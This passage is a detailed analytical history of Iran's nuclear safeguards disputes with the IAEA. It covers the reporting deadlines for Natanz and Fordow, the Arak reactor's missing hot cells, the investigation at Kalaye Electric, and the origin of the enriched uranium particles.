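Iran had no duty to announce Natanz when the exiles exposed it in August 2002, although many accounts treat the secret construction as Iran's original violation. The old 180-day text of Code 3.1 still applied, and the buildings were unfinished. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out the 180-day rule when it published the pictures, and noted that Iran had so far refused the stricter text that many other governments had accepted.

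Article 42 leaves the deadline to Code 3.1, though its words "as early as possible" arguably required more. The Agency never accused Iran of breaking the agreement by building the halls.

The dates are less favourable to Iran for the pilot plant. Technicians fed uranium hexafluoride (UF6) into the first centrifuge there on 25 June 2003, so the 180-day deadline fell on 27 December 2002. Iran did not declare the plant to the Agency until ElBaradei's visit, eight weeks after the deadline, and sent the preliminary design information only in May. If the visit had taken place in October or December, Iran could have met the deadline. The old text said "normally", which left some room, and by June the modified text had replaced it. The Agency did not include the delay in its lists of failures. Any lapse would be a matter of weeks, at the end of a project that Iran had lawfully kept quiet for about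 two years.

Iran had a new duty as soon as it accepted the modified text, because it had already decided to build both plants. This also suggests that May, about ten weeks later, was late.

| Site or activity | Situation in February 2003 | Did Iran have to report it by then? |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz commercial plant | Under construction, first centrifuges planned for 2005 | Not until it accepted the modified text on 26 February |
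| Natanz pilot plant | More than 100 casings in place | Arguably from 27 December 2002 |
| Arak heavy water plant | Under construction | No |
| Arak reactor | Planned, not yet announced | Not until 26 February |
| Making centrifuge parts at Kalaye Electric | Acknowledged | No |
| Testing centrifuges with UF6 at Kalaye Electric | Denied | Yes |
| Uranium imported in 1991 | Acknowledged | Yes, since 1991 |

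Iran's safeguards agreement would not have covered the heavy water plant at Arak even after it opened, and Iran had not yet signed the Additional Protocol, which would have covered it.

Iran's definite breaches, which the IAEA listed in June and November 2003, did not include the construction of the Natanz halls or the heavy water plant. The June list covered the 1991 uranium import, Iran's use of the uranium, the places where Iran had stored and processed it, and late information on two existing facilities and two waste stores. In November the IAEA added the centrifuge tests with UF6, the laser work and the plutonium experiments, and it counted concealment as a separate failure. The Board based its September 2005 finding of non-compliance on the failures in the November report, according to the Congressional Research Service, although it also cited Iran's history of concealment when it said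 the matter fell within the competence of the UN Security Council.

Boucher had made a different charge in December 2002, that Iran probably never intended to declare Natanz as part of its peaceful programme. Nobody can test this, since the site became public before the deadline. The cover story, the front company and Iran's declaration in 2000 that it would have its uranium enriched abroad all fit his reading. The scale of the commercial plant counts against it, because more than 50,000 centrifuges would need a steady supply of UF6, and the plant Iran was building at Isfahan to make the gas had been under regular inspection since 2000. To run Natanz in secret, Iran would also have had to hide a second source of UF6.

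The pilot plant would have been easier to keep secret. The UF6 imported in 1991, about a tonne, would have been enough for a lot of centrifuge testing, so the failure to report it was more serious than its weight suggests. If inspectors had known about the gas, they could have sealed the cylinders and noticed when any of it was removed.

### The Arak reactor and its missing rooms

In a letter of 5 May 2003, Iran told the Agency for the first time that it intended to build a research reactor at Arak, the IR-40, with a thermal power of 40 megawatts. The Institute for Science and International Security had already suspected such a reactor. Construction would start in 2004. The reactor's spent fuel would contain plutonium well suited to weapons.

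In August 2003 Iran told the Agency that it had begun research on heavy water reactors in the early 1980s and had decided in the mid-1990s to build one. Under the old reporting rule, it did not have to disclose this. Once it accepted the modified rule in February 2003, it had to report the project, but it took another 68 days to do so.

Iran said the reactor was for research, training and the production of radioisotopes, the radioactive materials that hospitals and industry use. In July its officials said they had tried several times to buy a replacement for the ageing research reactor in Tehran and had failed, so they chose a type that could use uranium and zirconium produced in Iran. They said making isotopes would take a flow of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ neutrons per square centimetre per second, which with natural uranium meant a power of 30 to 40 megawatts.

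That case was coherent, but the drawings did not match it. Making isotopes involves irradiating uranium or another target in the reactor, which leaves the target too radioactive to touch. Staff then have to process it in a hot cell, a heavily shielded room where they use mechanical arms and watch through leaded glass. Neither the drawings that inspectors received in July nor the updated design form that Iran supplied on 4 August showed any hot cells.

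The omission of hot cells could mean that isotope production was not the real aim, or that Iran planned the cells but had not declared them. Either possibility mattered because hot cells can also be used to separate plutonium from spent fuel. Press reports that Iran had recently tried to buy heavy manipulators and leaded windows abroad added to the Agency's suspicion. Agency staff argued that Iran would need a design for the cells to specify such equipment, so a design should already exist and Iran should have declared the cells at least in outline.

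Iran conceded part of this on 21 October. It said it had foreseen two hot cells for the project but had no design, dimensions or layout for them, because it did not know which manipulators and windows it would be able to buy. That is a reasonable explanation for the missing dimensions, since the thickness of a window affects the wall around it, but not for omitting the cells from a form describing an isotope reactor.

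On 1 November Iran disclosed tentative plans for another building at Arak, with hot cells for producing radioisotopes, and agreed to send preliminary design information in due course. The Agency did not include the missing cells in that month's list of Iran's failures.

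## The investigation of Kalaye Electric, 2003 to 2006

Kalaye Electric had a workshop in Tehran that inspectors could ask to enter, whereas at Arak they had only drawings to argue over. Iran also had to explain what its engineers had done in the workshop. The exile group had named the company in August 2002 as a front for the Natanz project. Kalaye Electric was a subsidiary of the AEOI, which later said it had moved its centrifuge research to the workshop from the Tehran nuclear centre in 1995. Engineers assembled and tested centrifuges there until the work moved to Natanz.

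In February 2003 the IAEA's head of safeguards asked Iranian officials about published reports of enrichment at the Kalaye Electric workshop. They acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, which Iran was not required to declare, as the IAEA noted in June. They also said, as they had at Natanz, that all testing had been done by simulation, without nuclear material.

### Six months to take a sample

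The Agency asked to visit the workshop and swab its surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Iran at first refused, arguing that it would have to grant such access only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not signed. The argument had some force, because routine inspections cover declared plants and the Agency had based its request on Iran's stated policy of transparency. The Agency could have requested a special inspection and taken a refusal to the Board, as it had with North Korea, but it kept negotiating.

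Iran let inspectors into part of the site in March. It kept one building closed, and officials said it was used for storage and no keys were available. Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May but could not take samples. ElBaradei repeated the request for sampling to Aghazadeh on 5 May and again at the Board's meeting in June. In July Iran told a visiting Agency team that it was still not willing to allow it. Later that month the AEOI proposed a timetable, and inspectors took samples between 9 and 12 August.

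Inspectors saw that Iran had altered one building considerably since March. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis, which measures material without consuming it. In August the IAEA said only that the changes might affect the accuracy of its sampling. In November 2004 it listed the renovation among the steps Iran had taken to prevent detection of nuclear material. It said the work had hampered the investigation because inspectors never saw the test equipment in place and could not take samples while it was there.

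The date Iran removed the equipment is less clear. Iran said in October 2003 that it had dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002, before the first visit, but the IAEA dated the dismantling to the spring of 2003. If the later date is right, some of the equipment may still have been in the workshop in March, when officials could not find the keys.

### Why the experts doubted the simulations

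While Iran was refusing to allow sampling at Kalaye Electric, the Agency had another line of evidence in the centrifuges at Natanz. Its specialists wanted to know how Iran had determined the machines' enrichment factor and separative output. The enrichment factor is the share of uranium-235 in the product divided by its share in the gas fed into the centrifuge. The separative output measures how much separation the machine performs. Engineers need both to work out how many centrifuges to connect in a cascade, a group in which gas becomes slightly more enriched as it passes from machine to machine. Iran had a design for a cascade of 164 machines and was planning a hall for more than 50,000, so an error in either number would have affected the entire plant.

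AEOI officials told the specialists in June 2003 that they had taken the enrichment factor from original centrifuge drawings rather than measuring it. This was hard to reconcile with their earlier account that the programme began in 1997 and relied on scientific publications and patents. The Agency asked to see the drawings, but it received redrawn copies in August and saw the originals only in October.

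After the June visit, the specialists concluded that the machines at Natanz were an early European design. They also judged that nobody could develop enrichment technology to that level from published information and computer simulations alone, without testing the process with UF6.

The specialists' judgement was an inference from how other countries had developed centrifuges, so it could not establish when or where Iran had run a test. A complete set of purchased drawings might also have replaced some of the testing. But Iran had trouble even with purchased drawings. Its officials said in August that their early machines had kept crashing, which they blamed on poor components. After hearing this fuller history, the specialists still found the claim that no gas had ever entered an Iranian centrifuge inconsistent with other countries' experience.

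Iran also changed its statements about testing with inert gases, which contain no uranium. In the spring of 2003 it said it had tested rotors both with and without inert gas. In August it said it had not used any gas. In October it said it had first tested with xenon, an inert gas, in 1998.

### Particles at two sites

On 11 June 2003, the Agency gave Iran the first results of its baseline sampling at the Natanz pilot plant. The samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium (HEU) that did not match anything in Iran's declared inventory.

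Iran replied in August that the particles must have come in on imported centrifuge components. That explanation meant giving up its claim that the programme was home-grown. Officials now said Iran had decided in 1985 to develop centrifuges, received drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987, and obtained about 2,000 components and some subassemblies from abroad. They still denied any test with UF6.

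A Western diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Preventing a Nuclear Iran Is a Delicate Task* said that Iran had reversed its position six times by late August, and only when it faced irrefutable evidence. The diplomat was not a neutral observer, but events at Kalaye Electric over the next two months largely fitted this description.

On 12 September the Board gave Iran until the end of October to declare all its imported enrichment equipment and to resolve the Agency's questions about gas testing. Four days later, the Agency told Iranian representatives that the August samples from Kalaye Electric contained both HEU and LEU particles that did not match Iran's declared material. This result was inconsistent with Iran's February account. Either someone had handled undeclared uranium in the workshop, or contaminated equipment had come from another country's enrichment programme.

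Inspectors then asked for the centrifuges that had stood in the workshop. In early October, Iranian officials told them that all the machines had been scrapped. In fact, Iran had moved them to another AEOI subsidiary in Tehran, Pars Trash. Iran brought the machines to Natanz, where the Agency's specialists examined them and took samples on 30 and 31 October.

### The letter of 21 October 2003

Iran admitted using the centrifuges with uranium before they reappeared. After the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council promised full disclosure, Aghazadeh wrote to ElBaradei on 21 October and acknowledged "a limited number of tests, using small amounts of UF6" at Kalaye Electric in 1999 and 2002. Iran said the machines had reached 1.2% uranium-235 in the last series of tests.

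That is about 1.7 times the natural share and well below the 3% to 5% that most power reactors need, but it was enough to show that the centrifuges separated isotopes. Iran later told the Agency that it had first fed UF6 into a single machine in 1999, and then into as many as 19 machines in 2002, when it began moving this work to Natanz.

The IAEA concluded that the workshop's equipment had been suitable for pilot-scale enrichment. Article 98 of Iran's safeguards agreement defines an isotope separation plant as a nuclear facility, so Iran had broken the rules by not declaring the workshop. It had also broken them by not reporting its use of UF6 gas or the resulting enriched and depleted uranium. Even under the old version of Code 3.1, the design information was due about six months before the first UF6 test in 1999.

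Little evidence supported the 1.2% figure. Iran had no detailed technical reports on the tests and no accounting records for the uranium. The man who had run the research from 1992 to 2001 met the inspectors and supported his account with his personal notebooks.

Iran had described the October letter as a full picture of its nuclear activities, but the letter left out a second centrifuge design. The machines at Kalaye Electric were the older P-1 type. The Agency suspected that Iran also had drawings of the more advanced P-2, based partly on interviews with former Iranian officials and partly on its work in other countries. Iran confirmed this on 20 January 2004 and said a private contractor had built and spun a few rotors from the design, without nuclear material.

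Officials first said that they had neglected to mention the P-2 because they were short of time. In February they argued that they had needed to declare it only under the Additional Protocol. The second explanation is legally sound if no uranium was involved. The first is harder to accept, because the AEOI had ordered the contractor's equipment moved to Pars Trash only a few months before the letter, and the same company was storing the dismantled machines from Kalaye Electric.

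### The missing 1.9 kilograms

The letter of 21 October also explained why some of the UF6 that Iran had imported in 1991 was missing. The gas had come in one large cylinder and two small ones. Inspectors found the loss when they checked the cylinders in March 2003, and Iran changed its explanation several times.

| Date | Iran's explanation | Evidence and the Agency's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2003 | The valves on the two small cylinders had leaked, and staff had noticed only a year before | One small cylinder weighed less than Iran had declared |
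| By August 2003 | The valves had failed and the gas may have evaporated in a store that reached 55°C in summer | Samples from the storage area contained particles of UF6, but the Agency did not find a leak technically credible |
| October 2003 | Engineers had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric, and it remained in the dismantled equipment | The admission fitted the specialists' judgement that Iran must have tested with UF6 |
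| February 2004 | The particles in the storage area came from leaking bottles of UF6 that Iran had made itself between 1991 and 1993 | The Agency still considered a leak implausible, and could pursue the question only if new information appeared |

The storage area was contaminated, so there was some physical evidence for the explanation given in the spring, even though it was false. Iran's admission of the centrifuge tests accounted for the missing gas, but Iran then needed another explanation for the particles in the storage area, and the Agency never established how they got there.

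The quantity was tiny. UF6 is 67.6% uranium by weight, so:

1.9 kg of UF6 × 0.676 ≈ 1.3 kg of uranium

1.9 kg ÷ 1,005 kg ≈ 0.19% of the imported gas

10,000 kg ÷ 1.28 kg ≈ 7,800

Iran would have needed to remove the same amount about 7,800 times to reach the ten tonnes of a significant quantity.

Inspectors noticed the loss because the gas was missing from small cylinders, where 1.9 kg made a noticeable difference in weight. In March 2003 they were checking each cylinder in a stock that Iran had just admitted to owning against weights that Iran had supplied. If engineers had taken the same amount from the large cylinder, which held almost all the rest of the gas, its contents would have fallen by about a fifth of one per cent, and the loss would have been much easier to miss.

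Iran had never reported importing the gas, so it was left out of the calculation of material unaccounted for. The accounts therefore balanced, and ordinary accounting would not have raised an alarm.

If Iran had reported the gas in 1991 and then processed it in a declared plant, a gap of 1.9 kg would have fallen just within the Agency's benchmark for measurement uncertainty. That benchmark is 0.2% at an enrichment plant, or about 2 kg for 1,005 kg of gas. Iran could also have recorded the gap as a loss, as it had done with much larger amounts of uranium at Isfahan. Seals on the cylinders would have revealed a removal that might not have stood out in the accounts, but inspectors can seal only the cylinders they know about.

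The missing gas aroused suspicion well before October. In the summer of 2003 the Arms Control Association reported that the missing gas suggested covert nuclear work. This was not proof, since a leak was at least possible, but it supported the same conclusion as the specialists' judgement about Natanz. The gas was valuable to Iran because engineers could use it to test the machines they planned to install by the thousand.

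### Where the enriched uranium came from

The admission did not explain the HEU, because tests that reached 1.2% could not have produced particles of 36%, 54% or 70%. If Iran was telling the truth about its tests, the particles must have come from abroad. Otherwise, Iran was hiding either a much more successful enrichment effort or a stock of imported HEU.

By November 2004 the Agency had taken about 300 environmental samples at the places where Iran said it had made, processed or stored centrifuge parts, and the results were mixed.

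| Particles | Where inspectors found them | Bearing on Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 54% uranium-235 | On imported parts and on rotors built from them, with some at Kalaye Electric | Supports it |
| Up to about 70%, with almost no depleted uranium | On imported parts, and at Kalaye Electric, including on its rotor-balancing machines | Supports it, because enrichment on the spot would also have left depleted uranium |
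| About 36% | Mainly in one room at Kalaye Electric, and on balancing machines moved from there | Counts against it, because the imported parts carried hardly any |
| LEU | The main contamination on Iranian-made parts | Unclear, because dust from the imported parts should have included HEU |

Many of the particles also contained more uranium-236 than natural uranium does. This isotope forms when uranium is irradiated in a reactor, so whoever enriched the material had probably started with recycled uranium. The gas Iran imported in 1991 was natural uranium, so enriching it could not have produced those particles. They must have come from a foreign source or from other feed material that Iran had not declared.

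The particles of uranium enriched to 36% were the most troubling. The IAEA reported in February 2004 that the contamination in that one room suggested "more than just trace quantities" of the material, and noted that certain research reactors outside Iran used uranium enriched to this level. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Says Iran Failed to Disclose Key Nuclear Activities* (2004), covering the same findings, said Iran might be concealing nuclear material it had imported or produced.

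A diplomat quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* made a similar argument from how unevenly the dust was spread. If Iran had nothing undeclared, the diplomat said, the contamination should have been even across its installations, and the concentrations suggested that someone had brought in material or equipment and then removed it. But the unevenness does not distinguish between the two possibilities, because a contaminated second-hand machine would also leave a concentration in the room where it had stood, and Iran had moved balancing machines out of the workshop.

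Iran had bought its centrifuge parts through the procurement network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani nuclear scientist, which made second-hand contamination more plausible. The deliveries included components for 500 centrifuges in 1994 and 1996. Iran said it had never received complete machines and did not know where the parts came from. However, according to a Malaysian police report of February 2004, cited by the Arms Control Association, used centrifuges had gone from Pakistan to Iran in 1994 or 1995. If so, Iran's denial about complete machines was false, but its explanation of the particles was more likely to be true, because used centrifuges would have carried uranium from their previous work.

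The IAEA did not name the country that had made the parts, but it needed samples from there to compare with those from Iran. In June 2004 it thought it was unlikely to be able to trace the 36% particles to that country's components. By November it had exchanged results with the country and visited three places in another state where Iran said the parts had been in the mid-1990s. It assessed that the data tended, on balance, to support Iran's statement about the origin of much of the contamination.

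Contamination from imported parts might also explain the LEU. Workers might have contaminated the Iranian parts by testing them on the same quality-control equipment as the imported ones. But the Agency did not rule out other explanations, including undeclared enrichment and undeclared imports of uranium.

In September 2005 the Agency reported that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of the HEU, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about all the particles, particularly the LEU. Two months later it was still analysing the sources of the LEU and some of the HEU (IAEA, 2005).

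Iran had therefore probably told the truth about most of the HEU while lying about the tests. Much of the dust that had made its denial so hard to sustain came from another country's enrichment plant, so it was not evidence of the Kalaye Electric tests. The specialists' judgement and the missing gas were more direct evidence of those tests. The particles did disprove Iran's February claim that its programme was home-grown, and once Iran had abandoned that claim, inspectors could ask what it had bought, from whom, and what it had done with the equipment.

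### From the finding to the Security Council

A formal finding against Iran came almost two years after the admission. On 26 November 2003 the Board strongly deplored Iran's breaches but did not send the matter to the UN Security Council. By then Iran had suspended enrichment and told the Agency that it would sign an Additional Protocol, as it had agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom on the day of Aghazadeh's letter. The Board warned that it would meet immediately if any further serious failures came to light.

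The omission of the P-2 came to light within two months. ElBaradei called it a matter of serious concern, and in March 2004 the Board deplored it but put off a decision on how to respond. Iran continued to file its overdue reports and disputed how much of its enrichment work the suspension covered.

The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. The resolution was its eighth on Iran in just over two years, according to the list in IAEA (2013). Twenty-two members voted in favour, including the United States, the three European governments and India. Venezuela voted against, and twelve abstained, including Russia, China and Pakistan, according to the text of the resolution.

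The Board's finding rested on the failures that the Agency had listed in November 2003, including the gas tests at Kalaye Electric. Iran had since corrected its accounts, so it could fairly ask why the same facts had become more serious. One political answer is that the Board lost its main reason for restraint in August 2005, when Iran restarted conversion at Isfahan, which it had suspended while it negotiated with the Europeans. Iran's corrections also did not undo its breaches, and the Board could have made the same finding in 2003 on the evidence it already had.

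In January 2006 Iran broke Agency seals at Natanz to resume enrichment research. The Board met again and, on 4 February, asked ElBaradei to report the matter to the Security Council. ElBaradei (2006) enclosed with his letter the Board's resolution and a briefing dated 31 January, which said the Agency was still investigating where the particles had come from.

Since January 2004, inspectors had been able to check the emptied workshop at Kalaye Electric under the Additional Protocol, which gave them wider access. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2006, the month its case was referred to the UN Security Council. It could then argue again, as it had in February 2003, that inspectors had no right to make such visits without an Additional Protocol in force.

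## Fordow and the rule on announcing new plants, 2003 to 2023

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, but it was still required to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. This rule is in the modified text of Code 3.1, which Iran had accepted in February 2003. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton pointed out in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (2009) that the rule belongs to the basic safeguards agreement and does not depend on the Protocol. By 2009, he noted, every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had agreed to the modified text, including those without a Protocol.

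### A suspension by letter

On 29 March 2007, five days after the UN Security Council adopted another resolution against it, Iran told the Agency that it had "suspended" the modified text. Iran said that it had accepted the text in 2003 but that its parliament had not ratified it, so it would go back to giving 180 days' notice. The next day, the Agency asked Iran to reconsider.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) answered that Article 39 of the safeguards agreement lets the two sides change the Subsidiary Arrangements, which include Code 3.1, by agreement, but that nothing in it lets one side change or suspend them alone.

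Acton thought the ratification argument absurd, because Iran had never asked its parliament to ratify the original Subsidiary Arrangements, which included the 180-day text. If ratification was necessary, the rule Iran was reverting to was invalid too. Iran had also agreed to changes in the arrangements as the Natanz plant grew, without asking parliament. A week before its letter, it had accepted a new inspection scheme at Natanz that included unannounced visits.

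Another defence of Iran's position, made by the international lawyer Dan Joyner in reply to Acton, was that the Subsidiary Arrangements might not be legally binding. Joyner agreed, however, that Iran's behaviour was a cause for concern and that his own reading had worrying consequences for the safeguards system. Andreas Persbo's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) was closer to Acton's view. Persbo wrote that the safeguards agreement refers to the arrangements throughout and would not be meaningful without them. But he acknowledged that the agreement does not explicitly state their legal force, and he called it debatable whether Iran had kept its agreement with the Agency.

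Iran's best argument came from the IAEA's own legal adviser. In the *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), delivered to the Board that March, the adviser said that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it "difficult to conclude" that following the old text was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. Article 42 of the agreement requires information only "as early as possible", and for some 22 years before 1992 the Agency had accepted 180 days' notice as satisfying similar wording. More than 60 countries with little nuclear material, and 27 with no safeguards agreement in force, were still not bound by anything like the modified text.

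From April 2007 Iran used its supposed freedom from the rule to keep inspectors away from the reactor site at Arak, arguing that a plant so far from receiving nuclear material did not need a visit. The Agency replied that Code 3.1 governs when a country hands over design information, not when inspectors may check it. Article 48 lets them check it at any stage of construction. The adviser took a firmer view here, calling Iran's refusal inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Iran let inspectors back into Arak in August 2009.

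Iran's reasons for suspending the modified Code 3.1 changed over the years. In a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 12 September 2013 received from the Permanent Mission* (2013), Iran said it had applied the modified text voluntarily and had suspended it because of Security Council resolutions that it considered illegal. Iran did not mention ratification in connection with Code 3.1. It gave the same reason for the suspension in December 2014, in a statement published by its state news agency, IRNA, as *Iran says honors IAEA Safeguards in nuclear program* (2014).

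Iran also argued in 2013 that the suspension did no harm, because the Agency has no inspection plan yet for a plant that is still being designed or built. But early notice exists to give the Agency time to make that plan. In making this argument, Iran also did not address the Agency's other complaint, that without early notice it was less confident that Iran was not building other plants.

### The letter of 21 September 2009

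On 21 September 2009 Iran told ElBaradei in a letter that it "has decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", which would enrich uranium to no more than 5%. It justified the plant as "passive defense", meaning protection through measures such as dispersal and shelter. It also said the infrastructure was in place and construction was under way, so the decision was not recent.

Three days later the United States, Britain and France gave the Agency detailed evidence that Iran had been building a covert enrichment plant near the city of Qom for several years. Their leaders announced this on 25 September at a summit in Pittsburgh (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009). President Barack Obama said the plant's "size and configuration" were inconsistent with a peaceful programme. AP's *Obama warns Iran* (2009) reported that Iranian officials acknowledged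 the plant but insisted they had reported it as required. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called it "perfectly legal".

The site was Fordow, a set of tunnels in a mountain about 20 km north of Qom. The Agency asked for access on the day of the announcement. Iran agreed when ElBaradei visited Tehran on 4 October, and inspectors went in on 26 and 27 October. They could enter every area, photograph the pipework and take samples, whereas Iran had taken about six months to allow sampling at Kalaye Electric.

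The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for 16 cascades totalling about 3,000 centrifuges. Workers had installed the mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets but no centrifuges, and Iran said it had brought in no nuclear material. The building matched both the design information Iran had submitted on 18 October and the detailed design information several governments had already given the Agency.

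Iran said it had built Fordow because of threats to bomb Natanz. In a letter of 28 October, it said it had set up protected "contingency centers" for various organisations. The AEOI had asked for one so that enrichment could continue after an attack, and had received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007. Iran said construction of the enrichment plant started then and that the plant would open in 2011.

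Iran's fear of attack was reasonable, and Israel and the United States bombed both plants in June 2025. Iran also had some reason to worry about telling the Agency, because the Agency's reports on Iranian nuclear plants regularly became public. But neither text of Code 3.1 makes an exception for a plant under threat.

The Agency asked to interview the project manager and the designers and to see the original drawings, to check Iran's dates and its account of the plant's purpose. It also asked whether there were other undeclared plants. Iran replied that no others were under construction or in operation. The reply did not cover plants that Iran had only decided to build, which the modified text covered, and on 6 November the Agency asked about those too.

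### When the work began

Iran's legal defence depended on when it decided to build Fordow. If it decided before 29 March 2007, it broke a rule that it then accepted as binding. If it decided later, it could at least argue that the old text applied, which would not have required it to report the plant before 2010.

| Start date | Who gives it, and on what evidence | Delay in reporting under the modified text |
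|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2007 | Iran, from its own account of when the AEOI received the site | About 21 to 27 months |
| Between June 2006 and June 2007 | Institute for Science and International Security | About 27 to 39 months |
| 2006 | The United States, and governments that told the Agency design work began that year | About 33 to 45 months |
| 2002 | Documents and a photograph that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 | About 79 months, counted from February 2003 |

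The delays are minimums, since a government normally decides to build before anyone starts work. Even by Iran's own date, the notice was almost two years late under the modified text, so the Agency did not need to settle the date to conclude that Iran had acted inconsistently with its obligations. But an earlier date was more useful to governments that wanted to show bad faith. A senior US official told reporters that Iran had begun the plant "with the intent that it be secret", according to the news agency IPS. A key part of the US charge was that Iran had broken the modified rule while it was supposedly applying it.

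Commercial satellite images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onwards. This fits poorly with Iran's account but does not disprove it, because the images cannot show what the tunnels were for. Iran said the AEOI had received a centre that was already "constructed and prepared", which would explain the earlier work. It would not explain why the governments' information dated the design of the enrichment plant to 2006, but the governments did not publish their evidence for that date.

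NTI, a Washington research organisation, lists competing estimates of when Iran made the decision and calls the date unclear. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Agency reported in May 2012 that it had asked Iran for information about the decision, and it was still missing some of that information in November 2015.

### The documents from Tehran

In early 2018 Israel seized Iranian nuclear files in Tehran. They included material on Al Ghadir, a project in the Amad Plan, Iran's programme in the early 2000s to make five nuclear warheads for missiles. Albright and Pabian (2018), in *Qom Site Layout*, laid a drawing from the files over a satellite image of Fordow and found that the tunnel entrances matched. They also identified support buildings in a photograph from the files as Fordow's, and used satellite images to date the photograph to 2004 or earlier.

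Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *Summary of Report*, concluded that construction of Fordow had begun as early as 2002 and that the plant's original purpose was to produce weapon-grade uranium, above 90% uranium-235. One file was a draft order for the heads of the AEOI and the Defence Ministry to sign. It would have made the ministry, instead of the AEOI, responsible for enriching uranium from 3% to over 90%.

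If this account is right, Iran's statement that construction started in 2007 was false, or at best true only of the AEOI's version of the plant. The match with the tunnels is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the files reached the public through Israel, an enemy of Iran that wanted to discredit the 2015 nuclear deal, and Iran has called other documents supplied by Israel fabricated. The order was also a draft, and the files do not show what happened to the plant after Iran cut back the Amad Plan in 2003.

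In October 2009, inspectors saw that the pipework in one of Fordow's two centrifuge halls matched Iran's declaration. In the other hall, workers were stripping out the pipework and cutting into the rock to enlarge the area where cylinders of UF6 are heated and fed into the centrifuges. Iran said that it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger heating equipment. By the next visit, in November, all the pipework in that hall was gone.

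Some inspectors thought these were strange mistakes for an organisation that had installed more than 8,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Engineers use small cylinders for highly enriched gas because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction, while a plant that starts with natural uranium can use large ones. A feed area too small for Iran's declared purpose might therefore have been the right size for making weapon-grade uranium. If so, the inspectors were watching workers convert the hall to its declared purpose.

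Albright and colleagues found this explanation the most convincing but acknowledged that not everyone accepted it and that some evidence contradicted it. In its November 2009 report, the Agency did not mention the stripped hall. It reported that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted, but Iran had submitted it only eight days before inspectors arrived. The match therefore showed that the declaration was accurate in October, but not what Iran had been building in August.

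### A plant too small for power stations

The Agency said in 2009 that it had questions about Fordow's purpose and how it fitted into Iran's programme. Other governments and outside analysts pointed to its small size. By Iran Watch's count, Iran planned to install 2,976 centrifuges there, about 6% of the more than 50,000 planned for Natanz.

The output of Natanz gives a rough idea of what Fordow could have done. Iran estimated that Natanz made 924 kg of low enriched UF6 between 18 November 2008 and 30 October 2009, and it was feeding gas into 3,936 machines just after that period ended:

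924 kg × (3,000 ÷ 3,936) ≈ 700 kg of UF6

700 kg × 0.676 ≈ 475 kg of uranium

A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of low enriched uranium a year, so Fordow would have needed about forty years to make one year's fuel for it. *Iran Update Number 138* (2009), a newsletter from the British-American think tank BASIC, reported that analysts considered 3,000 centrifuges too few for an energy programme but useful for military purposes. Gerami and Acton (2009), in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*, judged Fordow clearly better suited to military use than Natanz, which the Agency was monitoring.

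The seized files describe a small plant that would start with uranium enriched to about 3%. Albright and colleagues estimated that this would roughly triple its yearly output of weapon-grade uranium, compared with starting from natural uranium. One of the documents gave the expected output as enough for at least one or two weapons a year. Natanz could have supplied the enriched uranium, although Iran would have had to remove it from a plant under inspection.

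A small plant also fits Iran's explanation that Fordow was a reserve to keep some enrichment going after an attack. Such a reserve did not have to replace Natanz, and Iran said it could later install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. The size was therefore suspicious but did not by itself show that the plant was for weapons. The seized files, if genuine, strengthen the case for a weapons purpose.

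### Did Iran report Fordow because others had found it?

Iran could say that it had reported the plant itself, because it wrote to the Agency before the three governments did their briefing. But it wrote only three days before, and even by its own account it had kept silent about the plant for about 21 to 27 months. By then the governments knew enough to describe the design accurately, and they must have gathered that information earlier.

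Under the 180-day text, which Iran said applied, it did not have to report a plant due to open in 2011 until July 2010 at the earliest. Iran therefore reported Fordow at least nine months early and gave up the secrecy it said the plant needed for protection, so something other than the rule must have prompted the letter.

Iran might have meant the Fordow letter as a gesture before talks with the United States and five other powers in Geneva on 1 October. On 22 September, the day after the letter, it also sent design information for a planned power reactor at Darkhovin, which the Agency had been requesting since December 2007. In both cases Iran said it wished to cooperate but had no legal duty to provide the information. But Iranian officials had already announced the Darkhovin reactor, so Iran lost very little by sending its design information.

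Iran more likely reported Fordow because the plant had been discovered. This explanation best accounts for the date of the letter, and Iran had not reported Natanz before an exile group exposed it either. The case is circumstantial, since the public evidence does not establish what Iran's officials knew that week about foreign intelligence. If they had learned of the discovery, writing to the Agency was an easy way to strengthen their claim that the plant was legal.

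In the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom*, the analyst Peter Crail described the loophole that the Agency had refused to accept, which would let Iran build a plant in secret and, if it was exposed, say that the time to report it had not yet come. Crail said Iran had made similar claims in 2002. At that time, however, the old text did apply, and Iran was largely right about Natanz.

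### The rule after Fordow

On 27 November 2009 the Board called Iran's failure to report Fordow "inconsistent with" the Subsidiary Arrangements. Yukiya Amano (2009), who replaced ElBaradei as Director General, passed the resolution on to the Security Council. The resolution was not a formal finding of non-compliance, and the Board has never made one over Fordow. This is consistent with the legal adviser's view that Iran had broken the technical rules but not necessarily the agreement behind them.

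In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified text. Iran could no longer avoid this duty by disputing the Subsidiary Arrangements alone, so it also disputed the Council's authority. The order lapsed in January 2016 when the nuclear deal took effect, and Iran began applying the modified text again under the deal.

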